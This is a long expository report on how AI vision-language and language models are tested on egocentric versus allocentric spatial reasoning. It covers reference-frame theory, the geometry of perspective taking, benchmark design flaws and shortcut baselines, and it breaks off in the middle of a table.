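# Egocentric and Allocentric Spatial Reasoning in AI Systems: How It Is Tested and What the Failures Show

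## Two reference frames and three kinds of spatial question

Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, which way they face and how they lie relative to one another. Any description of a position or direction depends on a reference frame, which is the origin and axes used to state it. Suppose Ana and Ben sit facing each other across a kitchen table, with a cup near its north end. The cup is on Ana's left and on Ben's right. Both descriptions are correct because each uses a frame based on that person's own position and facing direction.

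When Ana says the cup is "on my left", her description is egocentric, meaning relative to the observer. "On Ben's right" and "at the north end" are allocentric, meaning relative to something other than the observer. "On Ben's right" uses an entity-centred frame, which takes its origin and axes from another person or object and the way it faces. "At the north end" uses a world-centred frame, which belongs to the environment. If Ana walks round to Ben's side of the table and faces the same way as Ben, the cup is now on her right, but the other two descriptions are still true. If Ben turns his chair round instead, only "on Ben's right" becomes false.

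A test can include three kinds of question about such a scene. "Where am I?" asks for the observer's pose, meaning their position and heading, and working this out is called self-localisation. "Where is it from here?" asks for an object's egocentric position. "How do these things lie relative to each other?" asks about a layout that stays the same whoever is looking, such as whether the cup is nearer the window than the teapot is. Self-localisation concerns the observer, but it fits the egocentric label awkwardly because an answer like "on the west side of the table, facing east" uses the room's axes. It also connects the other two questions, because an observer who knows their own pose can convert egocentric positions into a layout of the room and back. According to *Navigating space and the developing mind* (2025), people convert what they see into a map while learning a place, and convert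 the map back to find their way.

Most of the AI systems tested are language models or vision-language models. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by continuing the text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For a VLM, the observer is the camera, so egocentric "left" means left in the camera's view. A language model that receives only text has no camera, so the text has to place an observer in the scene ("you are standing at the door, facing north").

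### Where the terms come from

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term cognitive map in 1948 for a representation of where things are that does not depend on where the observer stands. Ladyka-Wojcik and Barense (2020), in *Reframing spatial frames of reference*, credit him with first proposing that memory can hold spatial information in this form. In one experiment, a rat learned to reach food by turning right at the centre of a cross-shaped maze. When it started from a different arm, it still went to the food, so it had apparently learned where the food was and not just which way to turn.

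Thirty years later, the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel located the map in a system centred on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. In *Précis of O'Keefe & Nadel's The hippocampus as a cognitive map*, a summary of their 1978 book, they argue that the brain must come equipped to impose a three-dimensional, non-egocentric framework on experience, and that this system provides it. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. In simple arenas, they fire there whichever way the animal is facing.

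In 1998 the psychologist Roberta Klatzky set out definitions that much of the later work adopted, and which *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* (Filimon, 2015) summarises. An egocentric representation locates an object relative to the observer, and an allocentric one locates it relative to something outside the observer. Klatzky also defines allocentric heading, the angle between an object's own axis and some external reference direction. Heading matters for entity-centred frames because finding what is "on Ben's right" requires knowing which way he faces as well as where he sits.

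Linguists needed a finer division because languages differ in the frames they use. *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (Levinson, 1996) distinguishes three. The intrinsic frame uses the parts of the reference object ("at the front of the truck"). The relative frame uses a viewer's left, right, front and back ("to the left of the tree", which becomes false when the viewer moves to the tree's other side). The absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north. Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, has no way to say "pass the cup to the left". Its speakers use words for uphill (roughly south), downhill (roughly north) and across, even to describe where two cups are on a table.

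Levinson and colleagues tested whether the habit goes beyond speech. Participants saw a row of toy animals on one table, turned 180 degrees to face a second table, and rebuilt the row from memory. The turn distinguished the two frames, because a person who remembered the animals as heading right would make them head right again, while a person who remembered them as heading north would now make them head left. Of the Dutch speakers, 95% kept left and right on at least four trials out of five, while 75% of the Tzeltal speakers kept the compass direction. People who had seen the same kind of scene had therefore stored it in different frames, though language may not be the whole explanation, because the Tzeltal speakers were also largely unschooled.

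Levinson also warns against treating the choice of reference object as the choice of frame. Somebody looking at a parked car from the side, with its front to their left, can say of the same ball that it is "in front of the car" and "to the left of the car". Both sentences locate the ball by the car, and only the axes differ. As a result, Levinson's classes cut across the egocentric and allocentric ones:

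| Sentence | Levinson's frame | Frame by whose position and heading it uses |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is in front of me | Intrinsic | Egocentric |
| The ball is in front of the tree, as I see it | Relative | Egocentric |
| The ball is at the chair's front | Intrinsic | Allocentric, entity-centred |
| The ball is to the right of the lamp, from your point of view | Relative | Allocentric, entity-centred |
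| He is north of the house | Absolute | Allocentric, world-centred |

The right-hand column is more useful for testing AI systems because it determines what a model has to compute. Levinson's distinction still matters whenever someone words a question, because "in front of the car" has two correct readings.

### The objection that all spatial coding is egocentric

Animals always see from a particular position, and Filimon suggests that all spatial representation may depend on egocentric frames. A window that is left of the door from the street is right of the door from inside the house, so "left of the door" depends on the viewpoint. Even compass directions may rely on an egocentric frame. Most people find it easy to point towards Moscow on a map of Germany with north at the top, but much harder when the same map is upside down, even with the directions marked. Filimon's explanation is that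 they mentally turn the map until north is "up" again. Some relations do stay the same from any viewpoint, such as which of two identical keys hangs next to a small round one. Filimon proposes that people judge these by recognising an object and then applying a rule, without any spatial frame.

Filimon makes a similar argument about place cells. In mazes where a rat runs between feeding sites, a place cell may fire when the rat crosses a spot in one direction but not when it comes back, which is unexpected if the cell only marks a location on a map. Filimon thinks such a cell may signal something like "I am by the door" without encoding where the door is relative to the window.

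Much of this depends on Filimon's definition of egocentric, which covers any representation that relies on the observer's own position, including an imagined or remembered one. If Ana pictures herself in Ben's chair and answers "right", she is reasoning egocentrically by this definition, even though the question was about Ben's frame. That may well be a fair description of the mental process, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, because nearly any correct allocentric answer could have come from an imagined viewpoint.

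The stronger replies to Filimon come from experiments that put the two frames in conflict. In *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025), LaChance, Gross and colleagues trained four rats to visit an unmarked zone in an arena with one deliberate landmark, a white card on the south wall. They then moved the card to a neighbouring wall. Direction-sensitive cells in the postrhinal cortex, which receives heavy visual input, shifted with the card, by 51 to 63 degrees on average for a 90-degree move. Cells in and beside the medial entorhinal cortex, which feeds the hippocampus, stayed aligned with the room. The rats mostly kept going to the correct zone. Filimon could answer that these cells still track the rat relative to the room, and not one object relative to another. The same answer would cover object-vector cells, which signal an animal's distance and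 direction to the objects around it, according to *Visual stimulus features that elicit activity in object-vector cells* (2021). Still, a signal that stays aligned with the room when the most prominent thing in view moves is world-centred in the ordinary sense.

Aagten-Murphy and Bays (2019), in *Independent working memory resources for egocentric and allocentric spatial information*, tested people's memory for the positions of coloured discs, with and without a landmark on the screen. The landmark made recall more precise for nearby discs and left it unchanged for distant ones, so remembering positions relative to the landmark did not impair egocentric memory. The benefit faded with distance, which counts against Filimon's suggestion, made about similar pointing experiments, that a landmark only helps people judge how far their eyes have moved. A better judgement of eye movement should help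 with every disc. When the landmark disappeared and reappeared slightly displaced, participants' answers for nearby discs shifted with it by up to about 80% of the displacement.

Other evidence favours Filimon. *Timing of Allocentric and Egocentric Spatial Processing in Human Intracranial EEG* (2023) reports recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains. Responses to the allocentric task tended to peak later than responses to the egocentric one, as they should if the brain derives allocentric representations from egocentric ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ladyka-Wojcik and Barense point to patients with hemispatial neglect, who fail to attend to one side of space. Some have only egocentric deficits and some have both kinds, but none have only allocentric deficits. They also review healthy ageing, which largely spares egocentric navigation but impairs allocentric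 memory for three-dimensional spaces. That pattern fits either view, because if people build allocentric memories from egocentric ones, ageing could damage that process. The more common view is probably that people store both kinds.

This dispute matters for AI systems because a model that answers an allocentric question correctly may have stored a map or may have transformed a single view. It is therefore safest to use "egocentric" and "allocentric" to describe questions and answers. Claims about how a model stores space need separate evidence.

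### Conflicting usage

Terms for spatial reference frames were already used inconsistently before AI researchers adopted them. Levinson found one psychologist using "deictic" for the same perspective that another called "intrinsic". Ladyka-Wojcik and Barense found "allocentric" applied both to memorising a flat map and to finding a spot in a three-dimensional room from a new starting point, although older adults do noticeably better on the flat map.

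AI papers also use "allocentric" inconsistently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, a method for improving VLMs, first describe the allocentric system as "world-centered", but illustrate it with a bartender who asks a waiter for the beer "on my right", which is an entity-centred request. In ViewSpatial-Bench, a benchmark that they use, the allocentric questions are about another person's viewpoint. In SnorkelSpatial, a benchmark about the positions of particles, "allocentric" means absolute position and "egocentric" means position relative to another particle. A question about another entity's frame is therefore allocentric in ViewSpatial-Bench but egocentric in SnorkelSpatial, so the two benchmarks' "allocentric" scores measure different skills.

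In the rest of this report, "egocentric" means relative to the observer, which for an image or video is the camera. "Allocentric" covers all other frames, and the report states whether each is entity-centred or world-centred. Perspective taking means working out what someone else sees, or where things lie from their position, and it needs an entity-centred frame. This report classifies each question by the frame it uses, even if its benchmark labels it differently.

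### Five points at which an answer can go wrong

Wang and colleagues use the example of a man facing the camera, with a bag on the left side of the picture. "The bag is to the left of the man" is true in the camera's frame. In the man's own frame the bag is on his right. Training data rarely makes clear which frame a description uses, and Wang and colleagues blame this for much of the trouble VLMs have with such scenes. If the question is which side the bag is on from the man's point of view, a model can go wrong at any of these points:

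1. Seeing the objects. The model may miss the bag or misjudge which way the man is facing.
2. Picking the frame the question means. A model that answers from the camera's viewpoint when the question asks for another one shows egocentric bias.
3. Holding the layout. The model has to keep the positions and headings available until it needs them. One photograph makes this easy. A video in which the man and the bag never appear together does not.
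4. Transforming the layout into the chosen frame. Here left and right simply swap, because the man faces the camera. If he stood at an angle, the model would have to work out a rotation.
5. Using the result in the answer. A model can correctly work out "right" and then choose the wrong option, or drift back to the side on which the bag appears in the picture.

One wrong answer seldom shows where a model failed. A model will answer "left" if it uses the camera's frame, if it uses the man's frame but doesn't rotate the scene, or if it misidentifies the man as having his back to the camera. Errors can also cancel out. A model that wrongly identifies the man as facing away, but swaps left and right anyway, will answer correctly. Wang and colleagues' system separates the steps: vision programs locate the objects, explicit geometry converts their coordinates, and a VLM reasons only over the resulting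 text. A tester can separate some of these causes more simply by first asking the model which way the man is facing, or by giving all the positions in words to rule out errors in reading the image.

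## Working out the correct answer in each frame

To work out where a chair is relative to a person standing by a lamp, a tester needs the positions of the chair and the lamp, the direction the person faces, and a little trigonometry. The same calculation gives the egocentric answer when the camera's position and direction replace the person's.

Draw the floor as a grid seen from above, with x running east and y running north. A heading h counts degrees clockwise from north, so north is 0, east is 90, south is 180 and west is 270. This is the allocentric heading of Klatzky (1998), in *Allocentric and Egocentric Spatial Representations*, with north as the outside reference direction. Somebody with heading h has two axes of their own:

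- forward = (sin h, cos h)
- right = (cos h, −sin h)

For a person facing east, forward is (1, 0), which is east, and right is (0, −1), which is south.

To place an object, subtract the observer's position from the object's. The result, (dx, dy), is how far east and north of the observer the object lies. Then work out how much of that lies along each of the observer's axes:

- ahead = dx sin h + dy cos h
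- to the right = dx cos h − dy sin h

A negative first number means the object is behind, and a negative second number means it is to the left. The bearing, the clockwise angle from straight ahead to the object, is atan2(right, ahead). This function takes the two numbers separately, whereas an ordinary arctangent takes only their ratio, which can be the same for an object ahead on the right and one behind on the left.

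An observer stands at (2, 1) facing east, with a lamp at (5, 3) and a chair at (4, −1). The lamp is 3 east and 2 north of the observer, which makes it 3 ahead and 2 to the left, at a bearing of −34 degrees. The chair is 2 east and 2 south, so it is 2 ahead and 2 to the right, at 45 degrees. To the observer, the chair is to the right of the lamp.

The subtraction only works if both positions are in the same coordinate system. *ReSTI* (Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) audited STI-Bench, a benchmark of precise measurements from video, and found an error in its questions about where an object lies relative to the camera in indoor scenes. The benchmark took the objects' positions from one coordinate system and the camera's from another, without converting between them. The resulting answers put objects a median of 2.61 m from the nearest real one, and put one white table more than 9 m from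 where it stood.

### The same chair for someone else

Suppose a person stands at the lamp and faces west. Their heading is 270 degrees, so their forward axis is (−1, 0) and their right axis is (0, 1). The chair is 1 west and 4 south of them, so it is 1 ahead and 4 to the left, at a bearing of −76 degrees.

The chair is on the person's left but on the camera's right. The observer faces east and the person faces west, so each of the person's axes points opposite to the observer's, and both coordinates change sign. Relative to the lamp, the chair is 1 unit nearer and 4 units further right in the observer's frame, and 1 unit ahead and 4 units to the left in the person's frame.

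The answer from the camera's viewpoint is sometimes correct from the person's viewpoint too. The chair is on the person's right for any heading between 14 and 194 degrees, which is half the circle. If the people in a test faced random directions, a model that always answered from the camera's viewpoint would therefore score about 50% on left-or-right questions, the same as guessing. It would score 100% if they all faced directly away from the camera and 0% if they all faced directly toward it. A score well below chance is therefore a much clearer sign of egocentric bias than a score near chance.

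*SpatialBench* (2025) describes a model making this kind of mistake. The question placed a robot on top of a projector, facing a whiteboard, and asked where the air-conditioning control panel was. The model identified all three objects correctly, but it used the direction the person filming was looking instead of the robot's, and answered "left" when the panel was behind the robot.

### From bearings to labels

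Most tests require a direction word rather than an angle, so their designers have to decide which bearings each word covers. *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the circle into eight directions, with "front-right" covering bearings from 22.5 to 67.5 degrees and "right" covering those from 67.5 to 112.5. With these ranges, the chair is front-right of the observer and the lamp is front-left. For the person at the lamp, the chair is "left".

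Other benchmarks use different ranges. *Thinking in Space* (2024), which introduced the video benchmark VSI-Bench, uses three schemes: left or right; left, right or back; and the four quadrants (front-left, front-right, back-left, back-right). In the second scheme, an object is "back" if the observer would have to turn at least 135 degrees to face it. *SAVVY* (2025), which tests models on video with sound, sets that limit at 120 degrees. An object 125 degrees to the observer's right is therefore "right" in VSI-Bench and "back" in *SAVVY*. In *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), "front-right" covers only 22.5 to 45 degrees, because the labels describe a 90-degree field of view. These ranges are conventions, so a model's answer counts as an error only if it has been told which one applies. VSI-Bench and *SAVVY* both state their limit in the question.

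Objects near a boundary between directions are hard to label reliably under any convention. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a bookshelf at (1.2, 0.5), a window at (1.2, 3.5) and a sofa at (3.2, 1.5). For somebody at the bookshelf facing the window, the sofa is 1 ahead and 2 to the right, at 63.4 degrees, so the answer is "front-right". If the sofa's recorded centre were about 17 cm less far ahead (taking the units as metres), the answer would be "right". VSI-Bench drops questions whose angles fall too close to a boundary. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of 5 degrees, which would rule out the bookshelf example. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) instead spaces the answer options 90 degrees apart, so "right" and "front-right" are never both options.

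The standing point can also be vague, since "standing by the bed" could mean any of several places. If it is uncertain by half a metre, the bearing of an object 1 m away can shift by up to 30 degrees, and that of an object 4 m away by up to about 7 degrees. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, leaves out standing points at objects that cover more than 1 m² of floor and requires at least 1 m between the objects in a question.

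The choice of labels also affects which mistakes a test can show. Sun, Xiao and colleagues gave a VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a video and a written list of the objects' true positions. They asked 53 questions about where an object lies for somebody standing at a second object and facing towards or away from a third. Applying geometry to the list gave the correct answer to all 53, but the model got 52.8% right. Of its 25 errors, 14 matched swapping left and right, 5 matched reversing the facing direction, and 4 matched reading directions off the scene's fixed axes. The sample is small and a match doesn't prove the cause, but inaccurate positions cannot explain these errors.

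Here is what each of those mistakes would give for the person at the lamp:

| Calculation | Where the chair comes out | Left or right | Eight labels | Four quadrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 ahead, 4 left | Left | Left | Front-left |
| Left and right swapped | 1 ahead, 4 right | Right | Right | Front-right |
| Facing reversed | 1 behind, 4 right | Right | Right | Back-right |
| North treated as forward | 4 behind, 1 left | Left | Back | Back-left |

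Only the quadrants give a different answer for each row. Answering from the camera's viewpoint gives the same result as reversed facing here, because the observer faces the opposite way from the person. If the only choices are left and right, a model that treats north as forward gets the question right by luck. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), which tested language models on text descriptions of grids, found similar reasoning. Models told they were facing another direction still concluded that smaller x values were on their left, which is true only when facing north.

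### Working back to the observer's pose

The calculation can also be reversed to find an object's map position, which is the observer's position, plus the distance ahead times the forward axis, plus the distance to the right times the right axis. Adding the observer's heading to a bearing gives a compass direction, so the chair, 45 degrees to the right of an observer facing east, lies to the south-east. *SpaceCast-Bench* has questions that need only this second step. They state which way the camera faces and ask for the compass direction from one object to another.

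Self-localisation is harder because the observer's heading is also unknown. Suppose the observer has a map showing the lamp at (5, 3) and the chair at (4, −1). It sees the lamp 3 ahead and 2 left, and the chair 2 ahead and 2 right. The observer's position and heading can be worked out in two steps.

1. Find the heading. On the map, the chair is 1 west and 4 south of the lamp, which is a compass direction of 194 degrees. In the observer's view, going from the lamp to the chair means going 1 back and 4 to the right, which is 104 degrees clockwise from straight ahead. The difference is 90 degrees, so the observer faces east.
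2. Find the position. For somebody facing east, 3 ahead and 2 left means 3 east and 2 north. The lamp is at (5, 3), so the observer is at (2, 1). The chair gives the same position.

One landmark wouldn't have been enough to determine both position and heading. An observer who knows only that the lamp is 3 ahead and 2 left could be anywhere on a circle around it, with a different heading at each point. If the position is already known, one landmark is enough to find the heading. *Conversational Orientation Reasoning* (2025) uses questions of this kind, set around a transport hub in Taiwan. A user says which exit they are at and that a certain restaurant is on their right. The map shows the restaurant to the east, so the user must be facing north. An observer who knows only the angles between landmarks needs three landmarks to find their position, and even three aren't enough if the observer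 is on the circle that passes through all of them. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes a self-localisation task, in which a model has to work out its position on a map from a single view.

Two landmarks give one more number than is needed to find the observer's position and heading, which allows a check. The distance between the lamp and the chair must be the same in the view as on the map (about 4.1 in both). This check can't catch a swap of left and right. An observer who saw the lamp on the right and the chair on the left, at the same distances, would calculate a position of about (6.7, −0.2) and a heading of 298 degrees. That pose fits both landmarks perfectly but is on the wrong side of the line through them. A third landmark off that line would reveal the mistake.

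### Relations that survive a change of observer

The distance between the lamp and the chair is the same for every observer, and so is whether a third object lies between them. Moving to another observer's frame shifts and rotates the whole layout, which leaves all distances unchanged.

Compass directions also stay the same, since the chair is south of the lamp whoever is looking. But an observer needs to know their heading to work them out. Somebody who has lost track of north can still measure every distance in the room but can't tell which object is farthest south.

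The clockwise order of three objects, seen from above, is also the same for everybody and can be found without a compass. Suppose the observer is standing on a doormat at (2, 1). The trip from the doormat to the lamp to the chair and back is clockwise, and it stays clockwise after the observer leaves. The step from the doormat to the lamp is (3, 2), and the step from the doormat to the chair is (2, −2). Multiplying the first step's x by the second's y, then subtracting the first's y times the second's x, gives 3 × (−2) − 2 × 2 = −10. A negative result means clockwise. The observer also gets −10 by using distance to the right as x and distance ahead as y.

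Left, right, in front and behind do change with the observer, as "left" did for Ana's cup when she walked round the table.

Swapping left and right in the observer's view puts the lamp 2 to the right and the chair 2 to the left. Every distance stays the same, because distance depends on the square of the sideways gap, and squaring removes the sign. The clockwise test doesn't square the sideways gaps, so its result changes from −10 to +10 and the trip becomes anticlockwise. The observer could not make the mirrored room match the real one by walking or turning.

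A model that stored a mirrored layout would answer every question about distance or betweenness correctly, so testers need at least some questions about direction or clockwise order to detect the error.

### What a single photograph leaves out

All of this assumes that the positions and headings are known. A photograph shows the direction from the camera to each object but not how far away it is. The chair in the example appears 45 degrees to the right, so it could be 2 ahead and 2 to the right, or it could be a larger chair 4 ahead and 4 to the right. The egocentric answer is "front-right" in both cases. For the person at the lamp who faces west, the chair is on the left in both cases, but ahead of them in the first and behind them in the second. If the person faced north instead, so that the camera saw them in profile, the nearer chair would be on their left and the farther one on their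 right, so even a left-or-right question can require depth. Wang and colleagues estimate a depth for each pixel, along with the camera's pose and optical settings, before they compute anything in another frame.

The calculation must also account for the camera's tilt. People often point a camera downwards, which gives its viewing direction a vertical part that has nothing to do with heading. The heading should therefore be computed from the horizontal parts alone, as atan2(east part, north part). For its questions about how far the camera turned, STI-Bench instead measured the angle on a vertical plane, which mixes in the tilt. For one indoor video the published answer was −162.97 degrees, but Sun and colleagues, in their audit, got +146.81 degrees from the same two frames. They recalculated all 185 answers of this type.

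Software can estimate depth and tilt from video, though not always accurately. When Sun, Xiao and colleagues did so, the estimated camera positions were off by a median of 0.39 m, and 59 of 404 reconstructed scenes were tilted by more than 30 degrees.

For questions in a person's frame, the tester also needs to know which way that person is facing. *ZoomGain* (2026), which deals with fine visual detail, has a rule against calling a person's hand left or right when that direction isn't clear. Li and colleagues used a program to estimate how far people's heads and bodies were turned. But for questions about where something lies from a person's perspective, they found automatic methods too inaccurate and labelled 864 examples by hand.

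## Wording the questions and ruling out shortcuts

A tester who knows every position and heading can still write a question with two correct answers. If a car faces the camera and a ball lies on the left side of the picture, "The ball is to the left of the car" is true in the camera's frame but false in the car's own. A model that answers "no" may have misjudged the scene or correctly used the car's frame.

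### When the question names no frame

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COMFORT, a test of this ambiguity. The model receives computer-generated images in which a ball moves round another object in steps of 10 degrees, and answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" A person also stands in the scene, so the question could refer to the camera's, the person's or the car's frame of reference. Some versions of the question specify the frame ("From the car's viewpoint, ..."), and others don't.

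When a question named no frame, Lee and colleagues compared the model's probability of saying yes with the pattern each frame predicts. In each pattern, the probability is highest when the ball lies exactly in the stated direction in that frame and lowest when it lies opposite. Six of the nine VLMs followed the camera's pattern most closely. The other three, all from the BLIP family, fit no pattern clearly better than the others. GPT-4o's average error was 0.35 against the camera's pattern and 0.51 against each of the others.

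English speakers also tend to use the camera's frame when nobody specifies another, so this default isn't a mistake. The models failed when the question did name another frame. InternLM-XComposer2 reached 85.6% accuracy from the camera's viewpoint, but every model scored close to 50%, the same as guessing, from the person's or the object's viewpoint. The models were also inconsistent. The probabilities of "left" and "right" for the same picture should add up to one, but GPT-4o's totals were off by 0.14 to 0.17 on average. Its probabilities also fluctuated more than random answers would as the ball moved around.

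Objects with no front of their own, such as balls, add another ambiguity because the speaker has to assign them one. English speakers treat the near side as the front and keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers usually apply their own axes unchanged, so the front of the ball is its far side. Tamil speakers usually rotate the axes 180 degrees, so the near side is the front and the ball's left is on the speaker's right. Lee and colleagues used machine translation to put their questions to GPT-4o in 109 languages. In both Tamil and Hausa, its answers fitted the English convention better than the speakers' own. A tester who translates an English benchmark and keeps its answer key would mark a normal Hausa reading of "in front of" as an error.

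Newer models also default to the camera's point of view. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) describes asking RoboBrain2.5, a model for robots, to mark the free space "to the right of the chair". The model used the camera's right, whereas people often mean the right of somebody sitting in the chair. Explaining in the prompt how to convert between the two did not reliably fix this.

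### Training a model to state its frame

In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer in both frames. Each training example has an image, a question that names no frame ("Could you describe where the plant is located?") and an answer in a fixed format. The answer describes the scene, gives the direction each of the two objects faces, and then gives their relation in the camera's frame and in the reference object's frame. GPT-4o drafted the first 500 answers, software corrected positions and depths, and people corrected the facing directions and the object-centred relations, where errors were most common. A model trained on these examples then wrote more, which people checked. After five rounds there were about 4,000 examples.

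Untrained models almost never specified the frame they were using. On ambiguous questions, 94.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers left the frame out, as did 99.3% of GPT-4o's and all of Llama 3.2's. Chen and colleagues also report that answers naming a frame were correct 67% of the time for GPT-4o and 100% of the time for Gemma 3. These accuracies mean very little because the published percentages fit a set of 405 questions, on which GPT-4o would have named a frame three times and Gemma 3 once.

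GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 against reference answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's object-centred descriptions scored 2.65 when the model was given only the required format, 4.16 when it was also given detailed instructions about frames of reference, and 6.25 after training. Some of the gain from training may come from style, because the reference answers have the same format as the training examples.

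In a harder test, a simulated robot had to find objects from descriptions such as "the plant right of the sofa", and usually only the plant on the sofa's own right counted. When the sofa faced the robot, the untrained Qwen model succeeded in 0 of 10 trials and the trained one in all 10. When a wheelchair faced away from the robot, the untrained model succeeded every time and the trained one only half the time. A wheelchair facing away has its right side on the camera's right, so the untrained model could succeed using only the camera's frame. Across all six scenarios, training raised success from 57% to 78%. However, "right of the sofa" can reasonably mean either the sofa's right or the camera's right, so the score partly measures agreement with Chen and colleagues' choice of reading.

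The safest rule is to name the frame in the question, or else leave it open and score which frame the model chose. Naming it takes some care. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) describes the same scene in three frames, with sentences like "The cup is to my left", "The cup is to the north" and "The cup is in front of the toaster". The toaster sentence is still ambiguous, like Levinson's "in front of the car". "On the side the toaster faces" would remove the ambiguity.

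A multiple-choice question can show which frame a model used only if each frame has its own answer option. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked 103 models how a string of characters looks to a monkey in the picture, and one of the four options showed the string as it appears from the camera. The models chose that option 75.88% of the time, and 91.3% of them scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. Without that option, these models would have had to choose another, and their scores could have looked like guessing.

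### Scoring without the image

A question with a clear frame may still be answerable without looking at the picture. The simplest check is a no-image baseline, in which the model answers the same questions without the picture. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 57 to 94% on 960 questions with the pictures and still scored 49 to 60% without them. Models that can't run without an image were given a plain grey one. In *Lost on Campus* (2026), a benchmark of outdoor spatial reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B scored about the same as guessing on the diagnostic questions without images and much better with them, so the wording contained few clues to the answers.

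A more targeted test removes only the evidence the question is about. For counting questions, *ReVSI* cut every video frame that showed the object, so the correct answer was always zero. People answered all of these questions correctly, while GPT-5.2 got 74.0% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 62.3%. Models fine-tuned on spatial questions scored between 0 and 8.1% because they kept reporting objects that weren't there. On object-size estimation, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both scored about 65 with the real videos, but with completely black videos InternVL3.5-8B still scored 50.3 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.7.

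In *Allocentric Perceiver*, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViewSpatial-Bench with and without images. Removing the images lowered its score by 14.80% on egocentric tasks but raised it by 1.12% on allocentric tasks, which this benchmark sets from the viewpoint of an entity in the scene. With images, the model scored between 26 and 36% on the three allocentric tasks, where guessing gives 25%. It did about as well from the question text alone, so these scores slightly above chance are no evidence that it can take another person's viewpoint.

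Wang and colleagues think the picture misleads the model, because seeing a bag on the left makes it more likely to answer "left" even when the question asks about the man's point of view. The gain of 1.12% is too small to show this by itself, since a score near 32% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points even with 2,500 questions.

A score that doesn't change when the picture is removed could also come from two very different models. One ignores the picture whenever the question is about someone else's frame. The other uses the picture every time but always answers from the camera's viewpoint, so it scores near chance when the people in the pictures face random directions. The no-image baseline can't distinguish these models, but separate scores for questions on which the frames agree and disagree can.

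### Common answers and option positions

A majority-answer baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer. On VSI-Bench, always answering "2" to the counting questions scores 62%. For the relative-direction questions, the majority baseline is 47.9% and random guessing scores 36.1%, according to *ReVSI*. GPT-5.2 scored 33.3% on those questions, lower than either method, though neither uses the video. After *ReVSI* rebalanced the answers, the majority baseline for its direction questions was 31.9%. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 34.0% on them, compared with 59.1% on VSI-Bench. *ReVSI* also corrected other faults, so removing this shortcut may explain only part of that drop.

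Yes-or-no questions need the same check. In COMFORT, the ball counts as "to the left" in 17 of its 36 positions, so always answering "yes" scores 47.2%. Three of the nine models scored exactly 47.2% from the camera's viewpoint, almost certainly because they always said "yes".

Some patterns are too complicated for either baseline to catch. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for them by training a text-only model on the benchmark itself. They divided the questions into five parts, trained the model on the text and answers of four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. On VSI-Bench the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, although the model never saw a video. On CV-Bench, another spatial benchmark, it rose by 13.1 points. When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer and one is a pile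 of books, for example, the books are the answer in 60 of 64 cases.

Models can learn these patterns without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement did not depend on the video. They then removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions to make a less predictable version. They cut 85.7% of the medium-difficulty direction questions, which offer left, right and back, but only 2.3% of the easy ones, which offer left and right. This may be partly because "left" and "right" each cover 135 degrees in the medium version and "back" covers only 90, so the three answers would come up unequally often even in randomly arranged rooms.

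The position of the correct option can also give it away. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a deliberately bad test in which models chose the number of blocks in an object from five options, and the correct one was always third. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without seeing any images by always choosing the third option. With the images, the twelve open-weight models scored 39 points higher on average than when they had to write the number themselves. Shuffling the options for each question removes this shortcut. Shuffling doesn't help if "left" is the correct answer more often than "right", so testers also have to balance the answers.

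### Gates

A gate is a control question that checks whether the model can see the details needed to answer the real question. For "Which side is the bag on from the man's point of view?", useful gates are "Is there a bag?", "Which way is the man facing?" and "Which side of the man is the bag on in the picture?" If the model gets one of these wrong, its answer to the real question is weak evidence about its perspective taking.

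*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that" whose use depends on the speaker's position. Models first had to identify who was speaking and who was looking. On questions such as "Is the object close to you as the speaker?", GPT-4o scored 91.4% and six other models scored at least 96.9%. Their mistakes with "this" and "that" therefore probably did not come from misreading the picture.

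COMFORT also has a gate, which asks whether certain objects are in the scene. GLaMM, a model built to link words to image regions, passed it almost perfectly but scored only 47.2% on the spatial questions, so its problem lay somewhere after recognising the objects. The two InstructBLIP models did badly on the gate, so their spatial scores can't be used to judge how they handle frames of reference. The gate can also mislead. In the scenes with balls, MiniCPM-V scored only 66.8 out of 100 on the gate but got 81.0% of the spatial questions right, which would be strange if it couldn't see the balls. A habit of answering "yes" could produce that result.

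Testers should report how many questions passed the gates as well as the accuracy on those questions. The pictures that pass are likely to be clearer, so a high score on them may not hold for the rest.

### Aligned and unaligned questions

A question is aligned if the camera's frame and the frame it asks about give the same answer, and unaligned if they give different ones. Suppose a test has 200 questions about what lies where from another person's viewpoint, each with four options, and half of them are aligned. Each unaligned question includes the camera's answer as a wrong option. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

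| Model | 100 aligned | 100 unaligned | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
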